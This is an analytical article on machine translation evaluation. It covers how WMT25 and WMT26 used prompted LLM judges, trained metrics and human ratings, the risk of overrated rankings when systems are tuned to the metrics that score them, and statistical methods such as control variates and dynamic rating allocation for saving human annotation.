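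| Judge or metric | Kendall, English–Chinese | Kendall, English–Russian | Changed verdicts, English–Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.31 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.22 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.16 | 51% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.05 | 0.09 | – |
| MetricX-24 XL | 0.05 | 0.06 | – |

For English–Chinese, CometKiwi-XXL picked people's favorite translation 14% of the time, while guessing would pick it about 12.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained metrics "completely fail" on this task. Noise in the human ratings lowers every figure in the table, but it can't explain the trained metrics' results, because the newer judges did much better on the same ratings.

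Prompted judges were the best at ranking systems in both 2025 and 2026. In many cases, that record probably makes it reasonable to expect them to succeed again, at least at telling a strong system from a weak one. But soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), the measure behind those results, averages over all pairs of systems, including easy ones, and a benchmark's main purpose is often to separate the few systems at the top. Expecting further success also depends on new systems resembling past ones, and developers have reasons to make them different.

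### The automatic and official rankings of WMT25

Many developers now build metrics into their systems. Of the 36 teams in the WMT25 translation task, 11 reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately. Some teams used GEMBA-ESA, one of the organisers' evaluation methods, as a reward in training.

Some translation systems now also use prompted judges to choose their output. For WMT26, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text and then improve the translation seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the candidates in pairs, and the team submitted the one with the most wins. The best official entry in that year's metrics contest was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is closely related to the model that chose these translations. Scoring the system with that metric alone could easily overstate its quality.

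The WMT25 organisers tried to limit such effects by putting the scores from five metrics of different kinds on a common scale and averaging them. Two were prompted judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three were trained metrics (MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi). For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++. They published the result as a provisional ranking to help teams write their papers, and later replaced it with the human ranking.

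The automatic and human rankings disagreed about the best system. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. People rated it considerably lower than the top systems, and its best official result was a rank between first and third for English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human evaluation, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. The automatic ranking still had some value, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was also the best of the small open systems in the human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues attribute its automatic lead to bias in the metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used preference training, which often relies on metric scores, so tuning to the metrics is a plausible cause, but comparing the rankings can't prove it.

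The changes were large for English–Egyptian Arabic, where people rated 18 of the 37 systems. Among these 18, Command A was 15th in the automatic ranking and third in the human one, while IRB-MT, a small system based on Gemma 3 12B, went from 17th to seventh. The table gives some of the automatic scores, where higher is better.

| System | Automatic rank among the 18 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge |
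| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 |
| Command A | 15 | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 |
| IRB-MT | 17 | 0.532 | 0.236 | 67.5 |

The trained metrics ranked Command A near the bottom. Used alone, GPT-4.1 would have ranked it joint third, as people did, though it would still have ranked IRB-MT only 13th. Before they had the human ratings, the organisers could not have known which of the five metrics would come closest to the human ranking for Command A.

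Metrics also influenced the official ranking, because the organisers could not afford to have people rate every system. They chose the eight small open systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the other systems. Systems that were not chosen kept their automatic ranking. IRB-MT ranked 22nd of 37 on automatic scores and was chosen only because some places were reserved for small open systems. A large commercial system with the same scores would have had no human ratings to correct them.

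### When the raters are the weak point

Human ratings are a poor standard if the raters are unreliable. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compared WMT's ESA annotators with better-qualified annotators who followed the same protocol. Per segment, WMT's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds and marked 0.65 errors. The better-qualified annotators spent about 148 seconds and marked 3.34 errors, about five times as many.

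People can also miss what a benchmark is meant to test. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, raters ranked ten systems on coherent documents and on incoherent ones. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.78, so about 40 of the 45 pairs of systems kept their order. The metrics ranked the systems identically in both conditions. The human ranking may have changed because raters noticed the difference in coherence, or only because their scores are noisier.

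Several studies have found that metrics agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In 2025 Lorenzo Proietti, Stefano Perrella and Roberto Navigli scored human annotators as if they were metrics, using WMT data. The best metrics often ranked as high as the annotators or higher, though the researchers urged caution in calling this human parity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that for some tasks, a language model's agreement with people is indistinguishable from the agreement between people. But both kinds of agreement varied a lot with the annotation scheme, language pair and subject. Human agreement was especially low for detailed MQM errors and for low-resource languages, so matching it in those cases is weak evidence that a metric is good.

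*Hy-MT3* describes an unusually direct test of TransRubric by Tencent. Ten professional annotators who had studied English each scored 651 translations, three for each of 217 Chinese or English texts. English translation experts then revised the ten sets of scores and averaged them to produce a standard. For every pair of translations of the same text, Tencent checked whether a rater's preference matched the standard.

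| Rater | Agreement with the standard |
| --- | --- |
| Best annotator | 61.29% |
| Second annotator | 60.37% |
| Third annotator | 60.06% |
| TransRubric | 59.91% |
| Average annotator | 54.7% |

TransRubric beat seven of the ten annotators, even though the standard was built from the annotators' scores, which should have favoured them. The order of the top four means little, since only nine of the 651 pairs separate first from fourth. TransRubric's lead of about 34 pairs over the average annotator is more convincing.

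Tencent also reports that TransRubric's scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. This isn't a fair comparison, because the first figure measures how much one judge's scores vary between runs, while the second measures how much ten people differ from each other. A low standard deviation also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a judge that always gave the same wrong score would have a standard deviation of zero.

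These results show that a good metric can replace a typical single annotator. Guttmann and colleagues found something similar for small open models that rank whole systems. But a benchmark doesn't have to depend on one annotator. Averaging several people's ratings cancels much of their individual noise, while repeated runs of one judge don't remove its bias. Tencent needed ten annotators and a group of experts to show that its metric was better than most of the annotators. Noise in human ratings is therefore a reason to collect better ratings, and more of them, for as many items as the budget allows.

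### A steady metric against a few ratings

Budgets are often small, though, and a small sample of ratings can be worse than a biased metric. Johnny Wei and Robin Jia made this argument in their 2021 paper on the statistical advantage of automatic metrics. The average error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Human ratings are unbiased if human opinion defines quality, but individual ratings vary a lot, so the average of a few is unreliable. A metric can score the whole test set, so chance hardly affects its average, but that average may be systematically wrong. Wei and Jia found that metrics predicted the better of two translation systems more accurately than people did when there were few human judgments or when the systems were close in quality.

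Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a 100-point scale, and the difference between their human scores on a segment has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 rated segments, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the human evaluation will rank the wrong system higher 34% of the time. Now suppose a metric underrates A, giving it an average lead of only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 2,000 segments, the metric's standard error is 0.22 points, and it ranks the wrong system higher only about 1% of the time.

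If a larger bias against A makes the metric's average difference −0.5, it picks the wrong system 99% of the time. A larger test set would make it pick the wrong system even more often. The metric's scores look equally precise in both cases, so a developer needs human ratings to tell the cases apart. Human raters would reach 95% accuracy with about 1,700 rated segments.

Wei and Jia's result is a serious objection to small human evaluations, and it justifies using a metric for many everyday development decisions. But it weakens the case for human judgments only where someone has already shown that the metric's bias is small for systems like the ones being compared. Tuning systems to metrics makes a small bias harder to assume, because it can create a bias that older data don't contain.

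### Using a metric to reduce the number of ratings

Organisers can combine a small, unbiased sample of human ratings with a large, biased sample of metric scores. Statisticians have long paired a measurement that is hard to collect with an easier one that is correlated with it, called a control variate.

For two systems, let *d* be the difference between their human scores on a segment and *m* the difference between their metric scores. People rate *n* randomly chosen segments, and the metric scores all *N* segments. The combined estimate of A's lead is

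$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_n - \lambda\,(\bar{m}_n - \bar{m}_N)$$

The part in brackets measures how unusual the rated sample is. Suppose A leads by 3 points in human ratings of the sampled segments. A's lead under the metric is 4 points on those segments but only 2 on the whole test set, so the sample probably happened to favour A. With λ = 0.5, the estimated lead is 3 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 2 points.

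The metric's bias cancels out. If the metric always scores A 5 points too high, both metric averages rise by 5 and their difference stays the same. With random sampling, this difference is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the metric is.

The choice of λ affects only the variance. If *N* is much larger than *n*, the average over the whole test set hardly varies. With σ for the standard deviations and *r* for the correlation between *d* and *m*,

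$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_d^2 - 2\lambda\, r\,\sigma_d\sigma_m + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value, λ = *r*σ_d/σ_m. Substituting it leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) \approx \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

An estimate from human ratings alone would have a variance of σ_d²/*n*. The combined method needs only (1 − *r*²) times as many ratings to reach the same precision.

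| Correlation *r* | Share of ratings still needed | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |

A mediocre metric therefore saves little of the cost of human evaluation. When Arun Chaganty, Stephen Mussmann and Percy Liang used control variates to evaluate summaries and answers to questions in 2018, they reduced that cost by only 7 to 13%.

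In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) developed the method for comparing translation systems, called it prediction-powered evaluation, and tested it on six WMT datasets. They added confidence intervals and a permutation test for small samples. They also proposed judging metrics by how many human ratings they save, using the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, which is the average of the squared correlation *r* across pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the ratings. Because the correlation is squared, a metric can have a high ratio even if it tends to score the worse translation higher. Such a metric can still save ratings because the human sample shows the direction of the correlation.

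The number of human ratings a metric can save depends on how well its score differences on single segments correlate with human score differences. A metric can therefore rank whole systems very well and still save few ratings. Pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), the segment-level measure at WMT26, also correlates score differences, so it gives a rough idea of the possible saving. The best official entry had a PDP of 0.736, which would correspond to a saving of 54%, and chrF's 0.601 would correspond to 36%. But PDP pools all pairs of systems, so the saving for two similar systems could be quite different. If these estimates are roughly right, the best current metrics could replace about half of the human ratings.

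Noise in the ratings also limits how many ratings a metric can save. Suppose two annotators' score differences correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent. Even a metric that matched the true quality exactly would then correlate at only √0.5, or 0.71, with one annotator's ratings, so it would save half of the ratings. More careful annotation would therefore also make metrics more useful.

When the rated sample is a large part of the test set, the method's saving shrinks to *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*), so rating half the segments halves the saving. Organisers also have to estimate λ from the ratings, which can introduce a small bias when there are few ratings. The method requires the rated segments to be a random sample, but at WMT in 2025 people rated only the texts on which the systems' translations differed most. Combining those ratings with metric scores for the other texts could therefore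 give a biased result.

It is harder to reduce human work with a metric in dialogue, because a metric can score only conversations that already exist, and in an interactive evaluation a person has to take part in each one.

### Spending the ratings on the best systems

Organisers can also save ratings by distributing them unevenly. If people rate 15 systems equally often, much of the work goes into measuring precisely how bad the worst ones are. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, let the ratings collected so far decide which system people should rate next. Their simplest successful method works like this:

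1. People rate the first five items for every system.
2. A program ranks the systems by their average scores so far.
3. It picks the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank, and people rate one more of its translations.
4. The program updates the ranking and repeats the last step until the budget runs out.

With 15 systems, the top-ranked system gets about 30% of the later ratings and the bottom-ranked one about 2%. Equal allocation would give each system 6.7%. Every system can still be selected, so one that starts badly through bad luck can recover.

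The researchers simulated this on 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, with 290,000 human evaluations. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all the ratings, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to mistakes among the top systems. Averaged over different budgets, equal allocation scored 0.924 and the new method scored 0.951. A method that looked ahead at the true ranking at each step also scored 0.951, so there may be little left to gain from better allocation alone.

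If the easiest texts come first, weak systems that people rate only a few times get averages that are too high, and the new allocation method's score falls to 0.849. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with a model that treats each rating as the system's quality plus the item's difficulty plus noise, and fills in the missing ratings before averaging. When the texts that were hardest relative to their annotation cost came first, this version reached 0.962, compared with 0.942 for equal allocation. The simulations used existing ratings, so they could not test whether annotators become stricter as they see more good translations.

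WMT adopted this approach in 2026. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all systems and that WMT would no longer use metrics to choose which ones to leave out. On its task page, WMT (2026) made exceptions for broken outliers and, if there were extremely many entries, for the worst of the large or closed systems. It also dropped the provisional automatic ranking.

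Zouhar and colleagues confirm that the organisers used dynamic sampling live. In practice, "all systems" meant one primary entry per team. For example, Kanojia and colleagues entered seven systems, and people rated only one.
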